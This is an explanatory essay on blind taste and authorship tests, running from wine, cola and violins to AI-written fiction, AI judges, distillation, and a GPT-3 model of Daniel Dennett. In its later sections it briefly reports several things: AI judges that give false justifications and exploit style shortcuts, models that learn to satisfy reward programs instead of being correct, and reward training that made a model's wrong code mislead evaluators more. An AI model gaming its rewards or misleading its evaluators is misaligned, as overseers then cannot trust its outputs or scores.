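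The trained drinkers may have preferred expensive wine because they perceive quality better, or because they have learned to like what critics like, and critics influence prices. Goldstein and colleagues cite research finding that the American critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. Graduates of a wine course that taught Parker's taste would then prefer expensive Bordeaux, even if they had become no better at perceiving quality. The data also can't separate the effect of training from that of talent, since people who taste well may be more likely to take a course.

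Many untrained drinkers have trouble telling wines apart. Goldstein and colleagues describe two experiments by Roman Weil in which tasters received three glasses, two of them with the same wine, and tried to pick the odd one out. In one experiment the wines were from a good and a bad vintage, and in the other they were a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. The more expensive wine cost about ten times as much as the other. Tasters picked correctly 41% and 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and about half of those who picked correctly preferred the cheaper wine.

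The best evidence in favour of experts comes from identifying wine, where there is a right answer. Candidates for the Master Sommelier diploma have 25 minutes to describe six wines and name the grape, origin and vintage of each without seeing a label. Most fail, but nobody could expect to pass by guessing, so some people can clearly learn to tell a great deal about a wine by tasting it.

This skill is different from scoring quality consistently, which Hodgson's judges found hard. It can also undo the blinding, as may have happened with the red wines in Paris in 1976.

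### The Pepsi Challenge and New Coke

In 1975 Pepsi began asking shoppers in Dallas to sip two colas from unmarked cups and choose one. More of them chose Pepsi, and the company turned the result into an advertising campaign, the Pepsi Challenge. Pepsi had an interest in the outcome, but Coca-Cola's own blind tests produced the same result. Malcolm Gladwell reports in *Blink* (2005) that 57% of Coca-Cola's tasters preferred Pepsi.

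Coca-Cola responded with a sweeter formula, which it tested on nearly 200,000 people. The new drink beat both Pepsi and the old Coke in blind tests, and on 23 April 1985 it replaced the old one. Calls to the company's telephone line soon rose from about 400 a day to 1,500. On 11 July, Coca-Cola announced the return of the original as Coca-Cola Classic. By the end of the year Classic was outselling both New Coke and Pepsi.

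One explanation is that sweetness is pleasant in a sip but can become cloying over a whole can, so a sip test favours the sweeter cola. Gladwell's main source is Carol Dollard, who had worked on new products at Pepsi and had often seen a sip test give one result and a take-home test the opposite. This is good evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree, though it comes from one person's experience and doesn't concern New Coke itself.

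Sales fit the explanation less well. By the early 1980s Pepsi was outselling Coke in American supermarkets, where people choose freely and buy enough to learn whether they like a whole can. Coke kept its overall lead through restaurants and vending machines, which often sold only one of the two brands. New Coke also sold well in its first weeks, and most buyers in company surveys said they would buy it again.

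The other explanation is attachment to the brand. People who had drunk Coke all their lives objected to losing it, whatever the replacement tasted like. Many complained before they could have grown tired of the new flavour, which supports this explanation. In two informal blind tests, Gay Mullins, who founded a group to bring back the old drink, either could not tell the two versions apart or preferred the new one.

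A 2004 experiment by Samuel McClure and colleagues supports the brand explanation more directly. They gave people two cups of Coke, one labeled with the brand's name, and told them the unlabeled cup might contain Coke or Pepsi. People preferred the labeled cup. In the same test with Pepsi, the label made no clear difference. If a name makes a drink more enjoyable, a blind test leaves out part of what people are paying for.

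Attachment to the old drink is the better explanation of the 1985 revolt, although sweetness may have inflated the new drink's lead in the blind tests. Most people probably did like the new flavour in a small cup. But Coca-Cola used the tests to decide whether customers would accept the end of the old drink, which blind tasting could not measure, however many people took part.

### Old Italian violins and new ones

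Violinists have long believed that the violins Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri made in Italy in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries sound better than any made since. In 2010, the French musical acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz, the American violin maker Joseph Curtin and their colleagues tested this belief with 21 experienced violinists in an Indianapolis hotel room. The violinists played three new violins, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. Neither they nor the people handing them the instruments knew which was which.

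The violin the players liked best was new, and the one they liked least was a Stradivari. Most players could not tell whether their own favourite was old or new. When asked who might have made the new violin he had just chosen, one player smiled and said, "I hope it's an [old] Italian," according to National Geographic's *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012).

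Curtin and Fritz note in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins* that four of the six violins were each at least one player's first choice to take home and at least one other player's least favourite. With so much disagreement among players and only three old and three new violins, the experiment could not show that new violins are better in general. It did show that the supposed superiority of the old violins was not obvious to players who did not know which violins were old.

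Musicians raised several objections. Players had only an hour for six instruments, and some people thought it takes years to get the best out of a Stradivari. The old violins were the ones that owners would lend, while the researchers had picked the new ones from a pool of about ten. The test also took place in a hotel room, which is a poor substitute for a concert hall. The cellist Steven Isserlis and the violinists Earl Carlyss and Frank Almond argued that the old instruments' real advantage is projection, meaning how well the sound carries to a distant listener. Isserlis and Almond added that an old violin or cello may seem quiet to the player but still fill the hall.

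*Stradivari in Paris*, from Joseph Curtin Studios, recounts that the French soloist Hugues Borsarello was exasperated by the hotel room when he read about the earlier experiment. In the next tests, held in and near Paris in 2012, ten well-known soloists each tried six old and six new violins for 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and another 75 in a 300-seat concert hall. A preliminary round had narrowed the choice from nine old violins and fifteen new ones.

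Fritz, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins*, then put the question of projection to audiences. Soloists played behind a screen that let sound through, in dim light and wearing modified welders' goggles so that they could not recognise the instruments. They played each pair of violins in the order A, B, A, B, and listeners marked on a line which one projected better. The four tests compare as follows:

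| Test | Judges | Place | Violins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis, 2010 | 21 violinists, playing | Hotel room | 3 new, 3 old | Favourite was new, least liked was a Stradivari |
| Paris, 2012 | 10 soloists, playing | Rehearsal room and 300-seat hall | 6 new, 6 old | 6 chose a new violin for a tour, 4 an old one |
| Paris, 2012 | 55 experienced listeners | 300-seat hall | 3 new, 3 Stradivari | New violins projected better |
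| New York, 2013 | 82 members of the public | 860-seat hall | 3 new, 3 Stradivari | New violins projected better, and listeners generally preferred them |

Six of the ten soloists chose new violins and four chose old ones, which is only weak evidence that soloists prefer new violins. If all ten had chosen by tossing a coin, at least six would have picked new violins 38% of the time. Four soloists chose the same new violin and three chose the same Stradivari, which suggests that the differences between individual violins matter more than their age.

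The results on projection are clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new violins led by an average of 0.19 in Paris, and an accompanying orchestra made almost no difference. The violin that players found loudest also projected best, and violins that seemed quieter to the player generally projected less well, contrary to Isserlis and Almond's suggestion that louder violins are weaker at a distance. The margin of error on the 0.19 is narrow, from 0.16 to 0.21, but it describes uncertainty about the listeners. Each hall had only three Stradivaris, so the margin can't show how the several hundred others would do.

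The Paris audience also heard seven soloists play their own violins with the orchestra for about three minutes each. Listeners could not reliably tell which violins were old. This partly answers the objection about playing time, because each soloist knew their own instrument well. But listeners did not say which performances they preferred, so the result shows only how well they could recognise an old violin.

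*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* points out that listeners preferred Stradivari's violins in other blind tests, which used recordings and let them switch between instruments as often as they liked. It objects to live tests because people have to remember one violin while hearing the next, and because the instruments are not equally loud. Playing the violins in the order A, B, A, B eases the first problem. The second is harder to dismiss in tests of preference, since people may mistake a louder violin for a better one, but it matters less in tests of projection, which are largely meant to measure loudness.

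### First impressions and long use

None of the violin tests lasted longer than two and a half hours per player, but a musician may keep a violin for decades. Curtin and Fritz accept that a quick preference may not predict long-term satisfaction. They reply that players reject violins after a few minutes in a shop, so first impressions have consequences even when they are wrong. Nobody buys an expensive instrument after twenty minutes, so in Indianapolis they asked players which violin they would take home for further trial, the kind of choice a buyer makes at that stage.

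Judging a violin over long use brings back the bias that blinding was meant to remove. Curtin and Fritz quote Magnus Nedregard, who thinks players expect almost anything from an old Italian violin and experiment for weeks until they find it. With a new violin, he thinks, they look for a strong, healthy sound and stop once they have it. If he is right, a violinist may grow to love a Stradivari partly because its name made the effort seem worthwhile.

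A fair comparison would give players old and new violins for several months without telling them which they had. That would be hard to arrange, because a violinist who practises every day in ordinary light would soon notice the wear on the varnish, and few owners would lend a Stradivari for so long. Cola is easier to test this way, because a company can send people home with a case of unmarked cans and ask them a month later whether they want another case.

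## Experiments that change only the author's label

Researchers have measured how author labels affect judgments of writing by keeping the text fixed and changing only the stated author, much as others have measured the effect of price on judgments of wine.

### Queneau against GPT-4

*The human-authorship halo*, by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin of Princeton University, draws on Raymond Queneau's 1947 French book *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney monologue and a science fiction story. GPT-4 then wrote its own version of each from Queneau's plainest telling and a short instruction naming the style.

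The 556 human judges each compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw the passages marked only A and B, another saw the true authors, and a third saw the authors' names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task. In a second study, 14 models judged passages from all 14. The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI's passage won.

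| Judges | No label | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they did not know who wrote them, but this preference disappeared when they saw the true labels. They also took longer without labels, about 116 seconds compared with 90, which suggests that judging takes less work when readers know the author.

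The judges had to say which passage fitted a style, so the blind result does not mean that GPT-4 wrote better than Queneau. Queneau often interpreted a style in an odd way. His science fiction version has invented alien words, while GPT-4's turns the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a space jacket. A reader could reasonably think that GPT-4's version fits the genre better but Queneau's is the better piece of writing.

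The 13.7-point shift among human judges may also partly reflect respect for a famous name. The true label on Queneau's passages named him and his translator, while the other label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The shift was about as large both times, but these repeats tested only AI models, so it is unknown how large the shift would be in people shown plain labels.

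The experiment also cannot separate a liking for human authors from a dislike of AI, because swapping the names credits GPT-4's passage to a human and Queneau's to an AI at the same time. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argue for the first explanation in the case of persuasive writing.

One of the 30 exercises is a lipogram, a text that leaves out a chosen letter, in this case e, so anyone can check whether a version follows the rule. Wright's translation never breaks it, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. GPT-4's version was chosen by 12 of 31 people with true labels, but by only 6 of 33 when the labels were swapped and it was presented as human work. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped the faulty text. AI models chose the faulty version in 11 of 38 judgements with true labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped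 labels. One model's explanation for choosing it included the false claim that the text had successfully left out the letter.

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices most on dialect, where no rule determines which passage is better. GPT-4's Cockney passage won 9 of 39 judgements under its own name and 35 of 39 under a human name. People's choices shifted by 11.6 points on the same pair. The models also changed their reasons, praising Wright's heavy phonetic spelling as committed to the accent under true labels but calling it caricatured or nearly incomprehensible under swapped ones. Across the second study, a model that judged the same two passages under true and swapped labels changed its choice about a third of the time.

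Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned this deference from training on human preferences, but they did not test that explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses one model to judge another's writing has more reason to hide the source than one who uses human judges.

### The same penalty with other texts

Label effects also appear with poems and stories more ordinary than Queneau's exercises. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some readers that a machine had written them and others that a person had. Readers who were told that a machine had written the text gave it lower ratings. This held for poetry and prose, for first-person and third-person narration, and for stories about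 humans, aliens, animals and robots.

Readers penalize texts labeled as AI-written even when a person wrote them. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) used only stories by human authors, and readers became less absorbed in them when they believed an AI had written them. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports the same reaction to an AI label whether ChatGPT or a person wrote the text.

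Readers can rate a text lower without wanting to read it less. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the first half of a story by GPT-4, and half of them believed that a named human author had written it. Readers judged the story more harshly under the AI label. But both groups were willing to give up about the same amount of pay, or do about the same amount of dull transcription, to read the rest. The label may have affected what people thought they should say about the story more than their interest in it.

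Whether a label effect is an error depends on what people are judging. If a judge is scoring how often the letter e occurs in a passage, becoming more lenient after seeing a human name is a mistake, because the count doesn't depend on the author. But a reader can reasonably enjoy a memoir less after learning that nobody lived through the events in it. The source is also useful evidence about factual answers, since someone who knows that a chatbot invents references has good reason to trust its references less. Blinding removes all three effects, including the reasonable ones.

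### Whether Weisberg's readers were blind

In August 2026 many news outlets reported that readers prefer AI stories to human ones, based on experiments that Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and her colleagues published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Some coverage described a blind test. For example, the summary of *Wpadliśmy w pułapkę. Wolimy historie pisane przez AI niż przez ludzi*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek Interia, says that adults rate AI stories higher if they don't know the author.

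In the rating experiment in *Bot or not* (Weisberg et al., 2026), each participant read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half the participants that a human had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. The experiment was not blind, because every participant was told who wrote the story, though sometimes falsely. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* described this correctly.

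The study used six stories with matching themes, three by AI and three by humans. Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026) reports 1,682 readers, while the preprint's abstract reports 1,498. Both say that readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing than the human ones, and that they rated any story higher if they believed a human had written it. AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

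This design can still compare the texts fairly. Human and AI stories were labeled as human-written about equally often, so the label can't explain why the AI stories scored higher. Random labeling balances readers' beliefs about the author across the two groups of stories instead of trying to prevent those beliefs, as blinding does.

In the Queneau experiment, GPT-4 won 54.7% of comparisons when the results under true and swapped labels are averaged, and 55.3% without labels, so the effects of the opposite labels almost cancelled out. The gap was a little larger for the 13 AI models, which averaged 47.0% with labels and 49.4% without. A properly blind version of Weisberg's experiment would therefore probably also have favoured the AI stories.

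The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it can't show whether the human label raised the ratings or the ChatGPT label lowered them. It may also underestimate the label's effect, because a reader who recognises ChatGPT's style may not believe that a human wrote the story.

The small number of stories is a more serious limit. Well over a thousand readers give a precise average for these six, but three human stories can't represent human fiction. Weisberg attributes the result to the AI stories being easier to read and take in. That ease may be part of what makes a short story good, or it may be a feature of style that would matter less to a more patient reader.

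In two further experiments, 905 other adults read one human and one AI story on the same theme and tried to say which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, and the researchers concluded that people could not generally tell the difference. But several hundred people guessing at random would almost never score as low as 40%. Those readers had probably noticed a real difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by taking the smoother story for the human one.

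### Recognising the source without a label

Familiarity with AI helped Weisberg's participants identify the author, but experience with fiction did not. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested five frequent ChatGPT users who had no special training in detection. Familiarity helped them too, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or rewritten to disguise their origin. They looked for words that chatbots overuse and considered how formal, original and clear the writing was.

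An average over many readers can hide those who can tell AI text from human text. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT and one by a human author. Their answers were inconclusive on average, yet 16.2% of them successfully distinguished the AI stories from the human one, more than luck would explain. Others must have leaned the wrong way to balance the average. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that the panel was blind to the source, and would miss both the translators who identified it and those who were confidently wrong.

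Results also vary with the kind of text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish AI news articles from human ones. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) read short justifications for moral and other choices and identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

The task is much easier for computers. *A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Jiabing Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark called EmoPrefer. A human rater watches a short video, reads two AI descriptions of the emotions in it, and picks the more accurate one. Developers then test whether an AI judge can predict the rater's choice from the video and the two descriptions. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, and the judge isn't told which system wrote which.

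The researchers built a simple predictor that used only the length of each description and which system had written it, without the video or the text of the descriptions. On 1,625 pairs it scored 65.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing gives about 50. An AI judge trained on the task, with access to the video frames and sound, scored 66.8. Length alone gave 56.1 and the system's identity alone gave 65.5, so nearly all of the predictor's improvement over guessing came from identity.

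The trained judges could not see the system's name, but its style could reveal it. A basic program that counted words identified the right system 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The systems' win rates with human raters ranged from 32% to 79%, so a judge could do well by recognising the systems and choosing the one that usually won. The trained judges seem to have done much the same. In the 552 pairs where the human rater rejected the usual winner, the judges still chose it 63 to 80% of the time.

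This finding concerns AI judges, and only indirectly the people whose choices they predicted. A system may win 79% of its comparisons because its descriptions are accurate, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. Jiabing Yang and colleagues say their results do not show that human preferences are a matter of style. But a judge's high score on the benchmark is not evidence that it checked either description against the video.

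Every pair in EmoPrefer came from two different systems, so the style always offered a clue. Someone who rates hundreds of these pairs could unintentionally learn that one style is usually right, and then check the video less carefully. The researchers recommend matching descriptions for length. They also recommend balancing the pairs so that neither system in a pairing wins more often, because recognising a system would then not help a judge pick the winner.

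### How a guess changes a rating

A rater who guesses the source is no longer blind, like the Paris judges who thought they recognised a wine. The effect on the rating depends on which source they guess and how they feel about it.

The figures from the Queneau experiment give a rough idea of how much guessing the author could change the results, if a guess affects raters as strongly as a printed label. GPT-4 would win 55.3% of comparisons among raters who suspected nothing, and 54.7% if half guessed the source correctly and half got it the wrong way round. If 90% guessed correctly, as a panel of experienced AI users might, and the rest guessed wrong, it would win about 49% (0.9 × 47.8 + 0.1 × 61.5), a narrow loss on the same texts. The real change would probably be smaller, since people are less confident in a guess than in a printed label.

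Recognising a text as AI-written can also raise its rating. Infobae reports that in Weisberg's experiment, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher marks to stories labelled as ChatGPT's. A panel of AI enthusiasts might therefore reward a style that a panel of novelists would mark down, even if neither panel was told who wrote the texts.

Wrong guesses don't always cancel out, because people tend to make the same ones. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has described research by Jeff Hancock and others in which people took the first person, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although these are poor guides. A text with those features gets the advantage of a human label whoever wrote it. An AI developer could exploit this by training a model to use them.

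Researchers can check whether raters guessed the source by asking them afterwards. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people compared moral judgements by students and by an AI on ten qualities, without knowing that an AI was involved. When then asked who had written the passages, only seven people, or 2.5%, suggested an AI, and more than half thought that undergraduates had written all of them. Yet once the researchers revealed that a computer had written some of the passages, the same people identified them more often than chance. They could recognise the source but hadn't been thinking about it, so a test of whether raters can spot AI text may overestimate how often they do so while rating, at least when nobody has mentioned AI.

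Raters who are asked at the start whether AI wrote a passage will look for signs of AI in everything they read. If they are asked after rating, they may guess AI because they disliked the passage. A correlation between guesses and ratings therefore doesn't show which influenced the other. To find out, researchers have to assign the labels at random, as Haverals and Martin did.

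## Models trained to imitate a stronger model or a philosopher

In early 2023, developers were training small, free language models on ChatGPT's answers, and several announced that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested such models with blind raters and with questions that have correct answers. The raters judged most of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models did no better on the questions than they had before training on ChatGPT's answers.

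### How a model learns from another model's answers

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text, which gives this base model most of the knowledge it will ever have. To make it imitate a stronger model, called the teacher, a developer collects questions with the teacher's answers. The weaker model, called the student, predicts each word of each answer from the question and the teacher's preceding words. Training then adjusts the student to make the teacher's actual word more likely. This process is called distillation.

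Tone and layout are easy to learn by imitation because they recur in almost every answer. If the teacher usually opens with an overview, continues with a numbered list and closes with a summary, 10,000 answers contain thousands of examples of that format, while a fact such as a minor composer's birthplace may appear once or not at all. The student can use the format for any question, but it has to learn facts more or less one at a time.

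Some of the examples may even do harm. If the teacher names a composer's birthplace and the student was never trained on text about him, the student has nothing to connect the name to, so it mainly learns to answer confidently without the relevant knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues take this argument from the AI researcher John Schulman and others, who think this stage of training teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

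### The crowd and the benchmarks

The students were GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The teacher's answers came mostly from the web, including about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. The researchers trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even the largest amount was tiny compared with the text used to train the base models.

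Seventy-one crowd raters then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests. They saw the two answers in random order, without model names, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The main independent check was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions like those people type into a search engine. The table lists the raters' verdict alongside measures of style and the share of these questions the models answered correctly. For the style measures, the last column shows how similar two ChatGPT answers to the same request were.

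| Measure | LLaMA before | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters found equal to or better than ChatGPT's | not reported | about 70% | – |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 31% |
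| Natural Questions, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 31% |

The imitation models nearly matched ChatGPT's style but fell further behind it on factual accuracy. They also did not improve on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, or on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short working programs.

In one published example, the question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older way of training a program through rewards. The main improvement is the critic, an extra component that makes learning steadier by estimating how promising a situation is. ChatGPT explains this in an overview, a list and a summary. The student's answer has the same layout and an equally confident tone, but it claims that REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", when standard REINFORCE has no critic. It also treats the actor and the policy as two things that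 the program learns together, although they are the same thing. A rater who had never studied the subject would have no reason to doubt the answer.

### How much the crowd missed

The 70% and 15% figures come from different tasks. The raters judged answers to a broad mix of requests, many of them for writing or ideas, and a model can draft a good email even if it can't name the singer of a particular song. Gudibande and colleagues do not report how many answers in the crowd comparison contained errors. They also removed requests for code because they did not expect crowd raters to judge code reliably.

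The 70% includes ties, which makes it hard to interpret. Two identical models would each score 70% if raters called 40% of the pairs equal, but only 55% if they called 10% equal. Still, raters preferred ChatGPT in only about three comparisons in ten.

Some of the improvement that raters saw was real. The base models often ignored the request, while the imitation models stayed on task. The imitation models also became more cautious, like ChatGPT, and produced less toxic text. The ratings reflected ability to some extent too. They soon levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew, but kept rising with the size of the base model, as the benchmark scores did.

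The fall in the benchmark scores may also exaggerate the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions scores answers by matching them to stored answers of a few words, so a student trained on chatty replies may lose points for giving the right name in the wrong form. In a separate run, the researchers trained students on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. This raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20% to 27%, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The test used different questions, so part of that gain probably came from learning to answer briefly.

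These reservations weaken the claim that particular wrong answers fooled the crowd, but the crowd's ratings were still a poor measure of general ability. Anyone relying on them would have concluded that a free model with 13 billion parameters had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, and every benchmark in the study contradicted that.

### What training on worked reasoning changed

The conclusion that imitation transfers little ability is now out of date, at least for mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1, that learned to reason by trial and error, with rewards for correct final answers. R1 writes out long workings in which it checks its work and tries other approaches. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. Like the student models of 2023, these learned purely by imitation, without rewards, but they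 imitated R1's working as well as its answers.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) independently re-tested some of these students. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so its scores can be compared before and after distillation. The middle column shows the version that Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions.

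| Test | Base model | Qwen's own instruct version | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 52.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 10.7% | 39.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 56.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| MATH-500 | 64.3% | 82.9% | 94.1% |

AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. Only the final answer counts on these tests, so style doesn't affect the score. The student models can't have memorised the 2025 AIME problems, because DeepSeek released the models before that year's competition. The instruct version achieved much of the gain on MATH-500 without R1, but only the distilled model made real progress on the AIME problems.

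DeepSeek also tried to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by trial and error, without a teacher. After more than 10,000 training steps, it solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for a distilled model of the same size.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on questions with bare answers and training it on the reasoning of newer commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on bare answers and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on reasoning, depending on the teacher. On the harder MATH problems, its score rose from 1.01% to 11.25% with bare answers and to between 12.09% and 16.33% with reasoning. The model may already have been able to do most of the arithmetic in GSM8K and needed to learn to write out the steps, which helped much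 less on MATH.

Student models seem to learn less from a teacher model's final responses than from its reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that students trained on a DeepSeek model's final responses learned less than students trained on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from those responses. This may help explain the failure of 2023, when students were trained mostly on final responses.

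The amount of data also matters. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists collections of worked solutions that range from 1,000 examples to 3.2 million. A thousand examples can be enough for a large student model, but a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained on that many solved only 10% of AIME problems in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025). DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size solved 37%.

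A model trained to imitate a stronger one picks up its style along with its ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding turns of phrase about as often as R1 did. This style may contribute to the ability, since a model that writes "wait" is more likely to go back and find its mistake.

Knowledge remains harder to pass on. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. The student started from a base model specialised in mathematics, so training on R1's examples could build on what the student had already learned. This fits the view that Gudibande and colleagues borrowed from Schulman, even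 though their general conclusion about imitation has not held up.

### Whether raters would still miss the gap

Improving imitation models does not make crowd raters better at noticing errors. The raters in 2023 overlooked the gap between the imitation models and the stronger model because they lacked the knowledge or time to check, and a new training method does not change that. However, no recent study seems to have repeated the crowd comparison with newer imitation models, so the evidence on this point is indirect.

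The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained a model with rewards rather than by imitation. Students checking its programs misjudged 31.3% of them before this training and 45.7% after. When the team instead rewarded the model for actual correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The choice of reward may therefore matter as much as the model's fluency. Models distilled from R1 imitate a teacher that was rewarded for correct answers, so they might mislead people less than the models that imitated ChatGPT did, but testing this would require human raters.

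AI judges show a similar gap between approval and correctness. In the last stage of R1's own training, DeepSeek added rewards from a program that predicts which answers people will find helpful. R1's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers and the score is adjusted for length, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, and its MMLU score fell from 91.0% to 90.8%. R1 did become better at following precise instructions, so the judge was not rewarding style alone. But DeepSeek had built the reward program from an AI judge's verdicts, using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark much like AlpacaEval, so R1 had in effect been trained for this kind of test. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training on such rewards can lead a model to exploit them, and DeepSeek used them only in the final 400 steps.

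Crowd raters can also recognize when a stylish answer lacks substance. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most raters preferred an answer with specific technical details to one that listed broad headings, but the program meant to predict their preferences chose the vague answer. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the program's weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often crowds get such choices right.

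### Picking out the real Dennett

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and then the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each without selecting the better ones. The 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

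The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answers 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary research participants, who had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

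A score of 51% looks like a coin toss, but with five answers it is a good deal better. The Bradley–Terry model extends naturally to a choice among several options. If Dennett's answer has strength d and each of the model's answers has strength g, then

probability of choosing Dennett = d / (d + 4g)

Setting this to 0.51 makes d about 4.2 times g, so the experts would pick Dennett's answer over a single machine answer about 81% of the time.

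That calculation assumes that the four machine answers were equally convincing. An expert who could always dismiss three of them, but had to guess between Dennett's answer and the fourth, would also score 50%. In that case, someone who asked the model a single question would usually have received an obvious failure.

### Telling answers apart and ranking them

Participants in the experiment were trying to identify Dennett's answer, which is a different task from choosing the best one, but accounts of the experiment easily treat the first as a measure of the second. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, cites such work as evidence that GPT-3 can write texts "comparable to those authored by professional philosophers". Schwitzgebel and colleagues themselves treat the difficulty of telling the answers apart as an indirect sign of quality. There is some sense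 in this, because Dennett was a skilled philosopher, and an answer that an expert takes for his must at least look like competent philosophy.

Readers can agree about which answer is better and still be unable to tell who wrote it. Suppose 100 readers see one answer by a philosopher and one by a machine, and all of them think the philosopher's is better. If half assume that the better answer must be human and half assume that machines now write better than people, only 50 will name the author correctly, which is the number expected from guessing. Something similar happened with the violins in Indianapolis, where most players had a favourite but could not tell whether it was old or new.

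Readers can also recognise an author without preferring either text. A spelling habit, or the way a writer refers to a colleague, may reveal the author but be irrelevant to the argument. Even if the Dennett experts had scored 100%, the machine's answers could still have been just as good as his.

Evaluators who try to identify the author's own answer also favour whatever is typical of that author. A model trained on a philosopher's collected works tends to reproduce his familiar themes and phrases, while the philosopher may say something new. This could be why experts sometimes picked a model's answer as Dennett's own, though the overall figures can't confirm it. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) similarly warns that a software score for how much a draft sounds like a particular author measures neither the quality of the writing nor its accuracy.

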